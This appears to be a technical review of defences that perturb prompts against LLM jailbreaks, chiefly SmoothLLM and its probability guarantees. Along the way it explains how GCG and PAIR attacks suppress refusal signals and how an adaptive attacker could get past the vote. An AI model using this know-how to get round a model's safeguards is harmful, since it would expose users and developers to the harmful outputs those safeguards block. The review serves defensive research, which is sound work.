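# Whether Structured Prompt Perturbations Restore Refusals in Jailbreak Defence

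## Refusals, jailbreaks and the idea of altering the prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to answer a harmful request it would decline if asked plainly. Developers train chat models to decline such requests, but researchers have published many ways around that training, along with many defences. Some defences retrain the model, and others screen its inputs or outputs. Another group changes the prompt before the model answers, in the hope that the jailbreak stops working and the model declines the request.

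A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the request. A garbled or off-topic reply is not a refusal, even when it is harmless, but much of the published evidence doesn't clearly separate the two. Many studies detect refusals by searching the reply for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) do in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found such phrases less reliable for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

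### How a model comes to refuse

A model trained only to continue text has little tendency to refuse requests, so developers add that tendency in later training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this for its reasoning models. The developers first give a model a prompt and the written policy for that kind of request, and record its reasoning and answer. A judge model filters out the unsafe answers. The developers then train on the rest with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to follow the policy without seeing it. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers safety-related prompts and a scoring model rewards the good answers. Under the scheme used before safe-completions, a good answer to a harmful prompt was a refusal.

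Training of this kind teaches a model to divide prompts into those it should answer and those it should refuse. Yuan and colleagues call this approach brittle, because the decision depends on the intent that the wording suggests. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with refusal training, two questions that requested the same figures about igniting fireworks material. The model fully answered the one written in dry, technical language and refused the one that stated its purpose slightly more openly. Nobody had optimised either prompt, so the weakness that jailbreaks exploit exists even without an attack.

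OpenAI changed its training target with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model now chooses between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The reward is r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each between 0 and 1, so it is zero for an unsafe reply and low for a safe but useless one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals towards replies that explain themselves. This makes any defence harder to measure, because a broken jailbreak on such a model may produce a safe partial answer. A count of refusals would miss that answer, and a count of harmful replies would not distinguish it from gibberish.

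Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model. A model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A "direction" is a pattern that researchers can add to or subtract from those numbers. *Minionese* (2026) traces this work back to a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions with these effects, rather than just one.

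Zhao and colleagues then separated the signal for refusal from the signal for harm. In three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found the harm signal mainly at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal signal at the end of the fixed template text that follows the request. To test whether the signals differ in kind, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Strengthening the harm signal on harmless requests changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal mostly left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal signal represents the act of declining more than any judgement about the request. The signals also diverged without any intervention, as the harm signal was usually low when models refused harmless requests.

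### What a jailbreak does to these signals

An attack can therefore succeed in more than one way. Zhao and colleagues found that machine-made suffixes and jailbreak templates weakened the refusal signal, while the harm signal in some cases stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal too. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three attacks on two newer open models. One suppressed the refusal signal, another the harm signal and the third both. The harm signal returned while the model was already writing harmful text, too late to turn the reply into a refusal.

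Researchers usually sort jailbreaks by how the attacker writes them. A token-level attack adds machine-optimised strings, often unreadable to a person. The best-known example, GCG, leaves the harmful request in place and tunes a suffix to go after it. A prompt-level attack uses fluent language, often written by another model. In PAIR, an attacking model proposes a prompt, sees the target's reply and revises the prompt. AutoDAN-Turbo works in a similar way, drawing on several strategies. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model scores as improbable, against both kinds of attack. On the open model Vicuna-13B, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3% but left PAIR's at 69%.

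### Why a small change might be enough

The case for perturbing prompts began with token-level attacks. In *SMOOTHLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed some of the characters in suffixes that GCG had built against two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Unchanged, the suffixes succeeded in about 98% of attempts on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2. The rate fell below 1% for some kinds of change when a tenth of the suffix's characters were changed. Their SmoothLLM defence randomly alters several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies.

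Lin and colleagues extend the claim to jailbreaks in general. They note that attackers find a working prompt only after many rounds of refinement by an algorithm or another model. They infer that working prompts are rare among possible prompts, and picture them as small, isolated pockets surrounded by prompts against which the model's safeguards hold. A small change should therefore move a jailbreak out of its pocket, whereas a benign request does not depend on being in one. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) write in *AlcaTRAz* that jailbreaks depend on precise cues, such as a role-play frame or an optimised string, while an ordinary question keeps its meaning when a little stray punctuation is added.

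The difficulty of finding a jailbreak prompt is weaker evidence than it seems that small changes will stop it from working. A long search shows that working prompts are rare along the route the attacker took, but it provides little information about whether slight variations of a working prompt also work. Search lengths also vary enormously. Robey and colleagues report that GCG uses about 256,000 queries by default to find one suffix, whereas the paper that introduced PAIR has "in twenty queries" in its title. And if a fluent jailbreak works through its story or argument, changing a few letters leaves that story or argument intact. Several later experiments provide evidence against fragility for attacks of this sort. The assumption that benign prompts keep their meaning after small edits has exceptions too. Lin and colleagues note that deleting "not" changes a sentence far more than deleting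 "a".

All of this concerns whether the attack breaks, which is easy to confuse with the separate assumption that the refusal then returns. Lin and colleagues state this second assumption explicitly. They reason that attackers start from a plainly malicious request, which the model refuses, and refine it until the model accepts, so disrupting the jailbreak should make the model refuse again.

But disrupting a jailbreak produces a new text that is neither the plain request nor the working jailbreak. If the surrounding story still disguises the request, the harm signal may stay too low to trigger a refusal. If the change has garbled the request itself, the model may not recognise anything to refuse. The measurements by Zhao and by Chua make both possibilities plausible, though this is an inference from their results on unaltered jailbreaks.

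*J-Anchor* (2026) offers some support for treating the return of refusal as its own problem. It studies prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply. The refusal signal faded much faster than the harm signal over the supplied text, and it recovered more strongly when attacks failed. When the researchers restored the refusal signal directly, refusals came back. However, their defence acts on the model's internal numbers, so it doesn't show whether changing the prompt could have the same effect.

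### What can happen after a change

Suppose a publisher has trained a chat assistant to keep the endings of detective novels secret. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. Another reader sends the same question with some extra text around it, and the assistant names the butler. That longer message is the jailbreak prompt. Now a defence alters part of the message before the assistant receives it, and one of three things happens:

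- **Refusal.** The assistant replies that it does not give away endings.
- **Harmful answer unaffected.** The assistant names the butler again.
- **Confused or nonsensical reply.** The assistant asks what the message means, or produces a paragraph about gardening.

The secret is safe in the gardening case, yet no refusal has returned.

Lin and colleagues mapped these outcomes with jailbreak prompts from five attacks. They added noise to a token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, and varied the noise strength from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05. As they expected, gibberish dominated at strengths above about 20. Below that, refusals and unaffected answers were interleaved, so a slightly larger change could undo a refusal that a smaller one had produced. They had instead expected weak noise to leave the answer unchanged and moderate noise to cause refusals.

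They also report that every jailbreak prompt they scanned had some noise strength that led to a refusal, and that the benign prompts had none. This means only that such a strength exists, so a defence that makes one random change could still miss it. Even their own search, with a limited number of tries, missed between a third and a half of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts.

Confused replies also complicate scoring. When Robey and colleagues altered prompts heavily, the model often answered that the question contained "a series of unrelated words and symbols". Several judges (the rules or models that label replies) are known to count such an answer as a successful jailbreak. Reš and colleagues instead score a reply with no answer in it 0 on their 0–10 compliance scale, the same as a complete refusal, reasoning that the attacker has gained nothing. The same confused reply can therefore count as a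 failed defence in one study and a perfect one in another. Reš and colleagues also saw rare cases where the model refused the original prompt but answered the altered one.

### Kinds of change and kinds of access

A random perturbation, as in SmoothLLM, changes random parts of the prompt in random ways. A structured perturbation follows a rule or respects meaning, such as inserting characters at fixed positions or paraphrasing the prompt. An optimised perturbation is selected through training or search because it makes the model refuse. The distinction matters because a model can refuse a request only if the request is still legible. Random changes damage both the request and the attacker's additions. A paraphrase might remove the additions and leave the request legible, which would favour a refusal over a confused reply, but it might also preserve the attacker's disguise.

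Structured and optimised perturbations overlap in practice. AlcaTRAz applies one rule for where to insert punctuation to every prompt, but it learns that rule through genetic programming, a search that breeds and mutates candidate rules. The search rewards low compliance with the harmful request, so an empty answer scores as well as a refusal. Lin and colleagues run a new search for each prompt and stop when the model declines. Their objective fits the idea of a restored refusal much better, but an extensive enough search might also find changes that make a model refuse ordinary requests. Results on benign prompts are therefore part of the evidence that a search restores refusals rather than creating new ones.

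Defences also differ in the access they need to the model. A white-box method uses the model's weights, gradients or internal values. A black-box method needs only the prompt and the reply, so a company that rents a model through an online interface can use it. SmoothLLM and AlcaTRAz are black-box defences, while J-Anchor and the main method of Lin and colleagues are white-box. Lin and colleagues also translate their altered embeddings back into words and try the resulting prompts on closed models such as GPT-4.1. The same terms apply to attacks. GCG is white-box because it needs gradients to build its suffixes, and PAIR is black-box because it uses only the model's replies.

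### Attack success rate and the meaning of "reliably"

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR. For n attack attempts, with J(i) equal to 1 if the judge counts reply i as harmful and 0 otherwise,

ASR = (J(1) + J(2) + … + J(n)) / n.

If the judge labels correctly, the remaining share, 1 − ASR, combines refusals, safe partial answers and confused replies. A fall in ASR from 98% to 1% means far fewer harmful replies, but any number of the others, including none, could be refusals.

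The claim that a perturbation *reliably* restores refusals is much stronger. The perturbation would have to work across attacks, and the perplexity filter shows that a defence can succeed completely against one type and fail completely against another. It would also have to work across models, which differ greatly in how vulnerable they are when undefended. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, GCG succeeded in 80% of attempts on Vicuna-13B but 3% on Llama 2, where a defence had almost nothing left to stop. Much of the evidence comes from open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, some of them from 2023, and may not carry over to current commercial systems.

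A restored refusal would also have to hold up when the test is repeated. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse flips when only the random seed changes. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least random word choice, and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time, and the study recommends at least three samples per prompt. One refusal after altering a prompt is weak evidence that the alteration worked, because the model might have refused the original prompt on a second try.

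Finally, a defence can make a model less useful to people with ordinary requests. Robey and colleagues ask that a defence reduce attacks, including attacks built with the defence in mind, without making the model needlessly unhelpful. They also ask that it run efficiently and work with any model. The helpfulness requirement rules out the easiest solution, which is to block nearly everything. In tests by Reš and colleagues, a filter called Llama Guard cut the average compliance score on attacks from 6.65 to 1.30 out of 10, well below the score with any other defence they tried. As they had set it up, it also cut the average score for answers to harmless questions from 8.62 to 1.10.

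## Random character changes with a majority vote

The fragility of GCG's suffixes is of limited use to a defender on its own. Robey and colleagues measured it by altering only the suffix, whose position they knew, but a defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains an attack or where it would be. Their defence, SmoothLLM, therefore alters several copies of the whole prompt and compares the replies. The idea comes from randomised smoothing, an image-recognition technique that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the classifier's most common label.

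### How SmoothLLM works

The defender chooses two numbers: N, the number of altered copies, and q, the percentage of characters to change in each. SmoothLLM then handles every incoming prompt in the same way:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and changes q% of the characters in each, choosing new places and new characters at random every time.
2. It sends each altered copy to the model and collects N replies. The model never receives the original prompt.
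3. A judge labels each reply as harmful or not.
4. SmoothLLM takes a vote over the labels.
5. It picks at random one of the replies that agree with the vote, and returns that reply to the user.

Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of change. The question "Who is the murderer in this novel?" has 34 characters, so at q = 10%, rounding down, each copy would get three random characters from a set of 100 letters, digits and symbols.

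| Type | Rule | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Pick q% of the characters and add a random character after each | Who is th7e murd#erer in thisB novel? |
| Swap | Pick q% of the characters and replace each with a random character | Who is t%e murdeKer iq this novel? |
| Patch | Replace one unbroken run of characters, q% of the prompt in length | Who is the mur9&xer in this novel? |

For the vote, let J(i) be 1 if the judge labels the reply to copy i as harmful and 0 if not. The result V is

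V = 1 if (J(1) + J(2) + … + J(N)) / N > γ, and V = 0 otherwise.

Robey and colleagues set γ to 1/2, which gives a majority vote. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), a later analysis of SmoothLLM, treats γ as an adjustable margin between 0 and 1. Raising γ makes the defence stricter, because a larger share of the replies must be harmful before the defence returns a harmful one. At γ = (N − 1)/N, which Robey and colleagues used in one variant, all N replies must be harmful.

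Suppose the detective-novel assistant receives a jailbreak prompt and SmoothLLM makes five copies. Two replies name the butler, two decline to give away the ending, and one asks what the message means. The harmful share is 2/5, so V = 0 and SmoothLLM picks one of the three harmless replies at random, which gives the user a one in three chance of getting the confused one. The vote blocks the attack but treats a failure to understand the same as a refusal.

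If three of the five replies had named the butler, SmoothLLM would have returned one of those three, even though the judge had labelled them harmful. A defender who trusts the judge could block the answer instead, and Robey and colleagues mention abstaining as a possible variant, but the version they tested uses the judge only to count votes. Any refusal the user sees therefore comes from the model's response to an altered prompt. This makes the results relevant to whether refusals return.

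### The original results

In the main experiments, Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on the same GCG suffixes, which had an ASR of 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 without a defence. They used two to ten copies, set q between 5% and 20%, and repeated each setting five times. Changing 5% of the characters halved both rates. With swap changes and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%.

Two copies already achieved much of this. At q = 10% with swap changes, the ASR was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. This is partly because the voting rule, with two copies and γ = 1/2, selects a harmful reply only if both replies are harmful.

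How well these figures measure refusals depends on the judge. For the GCG experiments, Robey and colleagues used a keyword rule from the original GCG code. On open models, it labels a reply a jailbreak unless the reply contains one of thirteen phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "Hello!". An ASR below 1% therefore means almost every returned reply contained one of these phrases. That is better evidence of refusal than the absence of harm alone. But the rule would also label "Sorry, I don't understand the question" as not a jailbreak, and do the same for a harmful answer that happened to include "As an example".

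Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), compares this rule with the majority verdict of three experts, who labelled 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. The rule wrongly flagged 23% of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed 16% of those that were. Its accuracy could differ on replies to garbled prompts. The requests were also less varied than their number suggests, since 24 of the 520 in the dataset asked for nearly the same bomb-building instructions.

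Robey and colleagues then tried the suffixes on five closed models of the time. Suffixes built against Vicuna succeeded in 28.7% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 24.9% on PaLM 2, 5.6% on GPT-4, and less than 2% on Claude 1 and Claude 2. SmoothLLM brought all five below 1%, though this was a small drop for the two Claude models. The SmoothLLM results are best cases, because the researchers tried 30 combinations of N and q and plotted the best one.

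PAIR's fluent prompts were a harder test. Robey and colleagues used JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests that also standardises the attack prompts and the judge. They compared SmoothLLM, using ten copies and q = 5%, with a perplexity filter and a simpler defence that deletes any word not in a dictionary. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
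|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Dictionary check | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Dictionary check | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but an attacker still had a good chance of succeeding. The drop on GPT-3.5 was much larger, but the perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success there nearly as much, so the PAIR prompts for that model may have been unusually strange. Against GCG, the perplexity filter did at least as well as SmoothLLM on every model, without generating ten replies.

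The judge for PAIR was Llama Guard, a safety classifier. According to Robey, it missed 47% of the replies that the experts considered jailbreaks, so the true success rates were probably higher both with and without the defence. The undefended rates also differ greatly from those in the main experiments, where GCG succeeded in 51% of attempts on Llama 2, compared with 2% here. The two tests used different requests, suffixes and judging. The apparent fifty-fold improvement on Llama 2 therefore depends heavily on the 51% baseline, which the second test did not reproduce.

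### Why a machine-made suffix is the favourable case

GCG builds a suffix by repeatedly replacing tokens and keeping the replacements that make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement. The search evaluates each suffix only as written, so there is little reason to expect the result to still work with a typing error. Changing a single character can also do more damage than the size of the edit suggests, because the model reads tokens and a misspelt word may split into different ones.

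The suffix's share of the prompt also helps the defence. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, on average about nine in the suffix and seven in the request. A model can usually still understand a request with seven wrong characters, but the suffix has no meaning to recover.

The experiments show that about ten random character changes are usually enough to break the suffix. This is consistent with nearly every character mattering, but does not prove it. Robey and colleagues formalize the idea by assuming that a suffix fails once at least k of its characters change, and from this they derive a formula for the chance that the vote blocks an attack.

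Refusals are also easier to restore against GCG because, once the suffix stops working, the prompt is a slightly misspelt version of a request the model already refuses. A PAIR prompt contains no such plain request, and its story or argument still makes sense after a few typing errors. SmoothLLM relies on the model's tolerance of such errors to keep benign prompts usable, so it can hardly avoid preserving much of a fluent jailbreak as well.

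With four copies or fewer, Robey and colleagues sometimes measured a higher ASR at q = 20% than at lower settings, because the keyword rule counted confused replies as jailbreaks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the protection that character changes give against PAIR as "moderate", and finds that they reduce ordinary performance too much. Robey and colleagues also became more cautious in their claims. In their preprint, they claimed attack success rates below one percentage point on numerous popular models. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they instead claim "improved robustness" against four named attacks, including PAIR, and acknowledge a "small, though non-negligible" loss of performance.

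### The developers' own adaptive attack

All the suffixes described so far came from attacks on undefended models. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM might look for a suffix that survives random changes, and Robey and colleagues tried to build one. GCG needs gradients, which indicate how a small change to each token would affect the reply, but SmoothLLM's random choice of a reply and its yes-or-no vote both prevent GCG from calculating them.

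One attack on SmoothLLM dropped the vote and optimised the suffix for its average effect over many altered copies of the prompt. The search failed within a few steps because character changes altered the number of tokens in each copy, so the gradients no longer matched in size. A second attack ran GCG on a stand-in for SmoothLLM that changes whole tokens instead of characters, which keeps the number of tokens fixed. This produced 50 suffixes for Vicuna and 50 for Llama 2. When tested on SmoothLLM itself, the new suffixes generally did no better than the old ones, and often did worse.

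Robey and colleagues conclude that GCG cannot exploit SmoothLLM in this way. The result is weaker evidence for the defence than it may seem, because an attacker who knows the defence can always use an ordinary suffix. If a purpose-built attack performs worse than the ordinary one, it is probably not the best available. The random noise may have hampered the search, or the stand-in may have differed too much from SmoothLLM. The stand-in changed tokens in the suffix only, whereas SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt, including the request.

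The test also covered only gradient-based attacks. PAIR needs only the model's replies, so it could run directly against the defended system and revise its prompts until one got past the vote. A person could do the same by hand. An attack on a gradient-based stand-in can't show how well SmoothLLM would resist either. Robey and colleagues suggest that future attacks should use meaningful text instead of nonsense suffixes, which would remove the feature that makes GCG's suffixes so easy to break.

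### The cost in queries

An undefended model answers a prompt with one call. SmoothLLM makes N calls, one for each copy of the prompt, so with ten copies it generates ten complete replies and discards nine. It does this for every prompt, including ordinary ones, because it has no way to identify attacks in advance.

Using more copies may not make the user wait much longer. On Vicuna with swap changes, Robey and colleagues measured 3.66 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.21 seconds with ten, presumably because the hardware processed the copies in parallel. A company that pays for each reply would still pay about ten times as much for ten copies as for one.

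The judge can add more model calls. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) lists as an advantage of SmoothLLM that it needs no second language model, unlike comparable defences that use one to paraphrase prompts or judge replies. This holds as long as the judge is something like the keyword rule, which takes almost no compute. If the defender uses a model to judge the replies, ten copies require ten more calls.

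Robey and colleagues call SmoothLLM "a cheap defense for an expensive attack" because GCG uses 256,000 queries per suffix. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but with ten copies their own figures give a factor of 25,600, or between four and five orders of magnitude. They also compare the queries needed to build an attack with those needed to answer a single prompt. An attacker can reuse a suffix many times, and the defender has to run the extra queries for every message.

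Most of SmoothLLM's efficiency advantage disappears against PAIR. In the setup Robey describes, PAIR runs 30 conversations of up to three attempts each, for at most 90 queries to the target. On average, it found a working jailbreak for Vicuna in 34 seconds, for less than three US cents. With ten copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM would use 90 queries to answer nine ordinary questions.

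## What voting over altered copies can guarantee

How much protection the extra copies add depends on the single-copy refusal rate, α, which is the probability that one altered copy of a given jailbreak prompt brings a refusal. Robey and colleagues define α slightly more broadly, as the probability that the judge finds no harm in the reply, so they also count confused replies. They call the probability that the whole defence blocks the attack the defence success probability (DSP).

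### How a vote changes the odds

With three copies and α = 0.7, the vote blocks the attack if at least two replies are harmless. All three are harmless with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. There are three ways for exactly two to be harmless, because any one of the copies could fail, and each way has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. The DSP is therefore 0.343 + 3 × 0.147 = 0.784, a little better than the 0.7 for a single copy.

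The same reasoning for N copies gives

DSP = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to t = N.

Here t is the number of harmless replies, C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose which copies produce them, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. SmoothLLM blocks on a tie, so five harmless replies out of ten are enough. The formula also requires the copies to be independent, which they are for a fixed prompt because SmoothLLM draws new random changes for each one.

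Voting amplifies whatever a single copy tends to do. With ten copies, α = 0.7 gives a DSP of about 0.95, but α = 0.3 gives only 0.15. The break-even point for ten copies is near α = 0.42, and below that, a single altered copy works better than a vote. Adding more copies doesn't help, because for any α below 0.5 the DSP falls towards zero as N grows.

The DSP can be much higher than the chance that the user receives a refusal. Suppose α = 0.7 because each altered copy has a 0.3 chance of producing a refusal and a 0.4 chance of producing a confused reply. Ten copies block the attack 95% of the time, but SmoothLLM picks its answer at random from the harmless replies, so the user receives a refusal only about 41% of the time.

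A stricter defender could block the attack if even one copy brings a refusal. The attack then gets through only if all N copies fail, so

DSP = 1 − (1 − α)^N.

| α | Majority of ten copies, ties blocked | Any one of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.999 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | over 0.999 |
| 0.9 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

Under this rule, adding copies always raises the DSP unless α is exactly zero. Reaching a DSP of 95% takes nine copies at α = 0.3 and 29 at α = 0.1, but adding copies also increases false alarms on benign prompts in the same way. With two copies, the two rules are identical because one harmless reply is enough to make a tie.

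### Why an average α misleads

The formulas apply to one prompt at a time, whereas experiments usually report an average over many. If seven of ten jailbreak prompts fail after any alteration (α = 1) and three always survive (α = 0), the average α is 0.7. With that average, the formula for ten copies predicts that the vote blocks 95% of attacks. Both the vote and the any-refusal rule actually block 70%, however many copies the defender uses. Using the average can also underestimate the defence. With three prompts at α = 1 and seven at α = 0, the average of 0.3 gives a prediction of 15%, but the vote actually blocks 30%.

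Real jailbreak prompts seem to vary widely in α, the chance that an altered copy draws a harmless reply. Against PAIR on Vicuna, the majority rule left an attack success rate of 47%. Robey and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which blocks the prompt if any of the ten replies is harmless, but the rate fell only to 43%. If every PAIR prompt had the same α, a 47% success rate under the majority rule would imply an α near 0.46, and the stricter rule would let through about 0.2% of attacks. A rate of 43% makes sense only if many of the prompts have an α close to zero.

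That comparison is hard to interpret because the stricter variant, as Robey and colleagues describe it, answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. That should have let most working attacks through, yet GCG succeeded in 2% of attempts or fewer. The scores therefore probably reflect the vote rather than the reply a user would have seen.

A second set of results supports the same conclusion. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested DR-Smoothing, a defence that repairs each altered copy before the model answers it. With patch changes on Llama 2, it let through 1.0% of GCG attacks with two copies and 0.8% with ten. If every prompt had the same α, the 1.0% figure would imply α = 0.9, and ten copies should have let through about 0.015%. The difference arises partly because only 49.4% of the attacks worked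 without a defence, so about half the prompts presumably already had an α near 1.

The formula can also reveal inconsistent results. In Robey and colleagues' tests at q = 10%, two copies let through between 13.9% and 39.8% of GCG attacks on Vicuna, depending on the kind of change, so a single copy must let through at least as many. That is hard to reconcile with the rates below 1% for some changes to the suffix alone, unless the keyword rule counted some confused replies as jailbreaks.

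### Calculating α from the fragility of a suffix

Robey and colleagues obtain a guarantee without measuring α for each prompt by assuming that a suffix fails if and only if at least k of its characters change. They call such a suffix *k-unstable*. Under this assumption, α is the probability that SmoothLLM changes at least k characters of the suffix.

Suppose that the prompt has m characters, that s of them belong to the suffix, and that SmoothLLM picks M characters to swap. The probability that exactly i of these fall in the suffix is

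Pr(i) = C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

Summing this from i = k gives α, apart from a small correction for random characters that happen to match the ones they replace. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(s, i) belongs, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* has the correct term. For a single change to a ten-character prompt that includes a five-character suffix, their version gives a one in ten chance of hitting the suffix, but the correct chance is one in two.

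For the average attacked prompt on Llama 2, with 16 swaps at q = 10%, the corrected formula puts α at about 0.99 if k = 5 and about 0.8 if k = 8. With k = 8, voting over ten copies gives a DSP of 0.99. If k were 12, α would be about 0.1, and the same vote would block roughly one attack in a thousand. The guarantee can therefore be very strong or almost worthless depending on k. Robey and colleagues assume the value of k and plot results for 2, 5 and 8.

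### Attacks that survive any number of changes

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether such a k exists. They built GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 harmful requests, changed increasing numbers of characters, and measured the ASR on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. If the attacks were k-unstable, the ASR would drop to zero at some point. Instead it fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. They fitted the curve

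ASR(i) = a × e^(−bi) + c,

where i is the number of changed characters. Their explanation for the decay is that an attack depends on a few critical characters. If each change has the same independent chance p of hitting one, the chance that i changes all miss is (1 − p)^i, which shrinks exponentially. The constant c is a floor, the success rate that remains after any number of changes. PAIR generally had a higher floor and a slower decay than GCG, as one would expect of an attack that works through meaning.

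They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero gives back the original guarantee that k changes always break the attack. The floor limits how strict a defender can be, because no k satisfies the condition for an ε below c. The new lower bound on α is

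α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k changes fall in the suffix).

In the worked example, an organisation wants a DSP of at least 95% for Llama 2 against GCG and accepts ε = 0.05. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps 24. The fitted curve for swaps, 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, drops below 0.05 at i = 5.5, so k = 6. The probability that at least six of the 24 changes fall in the suffix is 0.978, which gives α ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.93.

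Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that N = 10 is typically sufficient and list it among the parameters that the organisation requires. Ten copies are enough, but far more than their own formula requires. One copy falls just short, with a DSP of 0.93, while two give 1 − 0.07² = 0.995. Three give slightly less, 0.986, because an odd number of copies can't tie. Ten give more than 0.9999.

The paper gives a second fit for Llama 2 and GCG, 0.165 × e^(−0.112i) + 0.043. One passage attributes this fit to patch changes but cites the plot for swaps. The patch label is almost certainly right, because the appendix reports a slower decay and a slightly higher floor for patches. With the patch curve, ε = 0.05 requires k = 28, but the defence changes only 24 characters, so the example has no solution.

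Both fits have a more basic problem, which is that the swap curve starts at an ASR of about 31% with no changes, so most of the suffixes evidently didn't work in the first place. At six changes the ASR falls to about 4.4%. If those successes all come from suffixes that worked originally, about 14% of the working suffixes survive six changes, nearly three times the ε in the example. Two copies would still reach 95% if every suffix had the same chance of surviving, but the measurement is an average over prompts and can't show whether that is true. A floor of 1.3% could mean that every suffix survives 1.3% of the time, which voting would almost eliminate, or that 1.3% of suffixes survive every time, which voting could not stop.

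The starting point of the curve matters even more for patches. A 24-character patch can sit in 217 positions in the example prompt, and in 117 of them it misses the suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's bound counts 79% of these misses as successful defences, because the curve predicts that 79% of attacks will fail without any change. But a suffix that works should still work when the patch misses it, unless the damage to the request matters. With k = 10 and ε = 0.10, their bound gives an α of 0.84 and a DSP of 0.998 for ten copies. If changes below the threshold are assumed never to stop the attack, α falls to 0.38 and the DSP to 0.31.

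### A threshold for any kind of change

Lin and colleagues offer a theorem that covers any defence of this type, whether it swaps characters or paraphrases. It makes no assumption about suffixes. To reach a DSP of at least 1 − ε with N copies, they write, the single-copy rate must satisfy

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

The symbol ε now stands for the failure rate of the whole defence. The theorem comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its expected value. If α is the expected share of refusals, the actual share among N replies falls below α − √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)) with probability at most ε. Requiring this lower limit to be at least one half gives the theorem. The proof in the appendix starts from a two-sided version of the inequality and drops a factor of two, but the one-sided version gives the stated theorem directly.

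Lin and colleagues prove only that the condition is sufficient, although they call it necessary and the bound tight. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the theorem's threshold for α is 0.89, whereas the exact binomial sum reaches 95% at about 0.70. A defender who treated the threshold as a requirement would reject many settings that work. For five copies or fewer, the threshold exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the researchers' own test with two copies. The exact sum for that test reaches 95% at α = 0.78. The gap narrows as N grows, and at 100 copies the threshold is 0.62 and the exact figure is about 0.58. Since the binomial sum is easy to compute, the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the required α falls as copies are added.

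They then try to say how strongly a defender must alter the prompt. They write α(q) for the refusal rate when a share q of the prompt changes, and assume that

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq,

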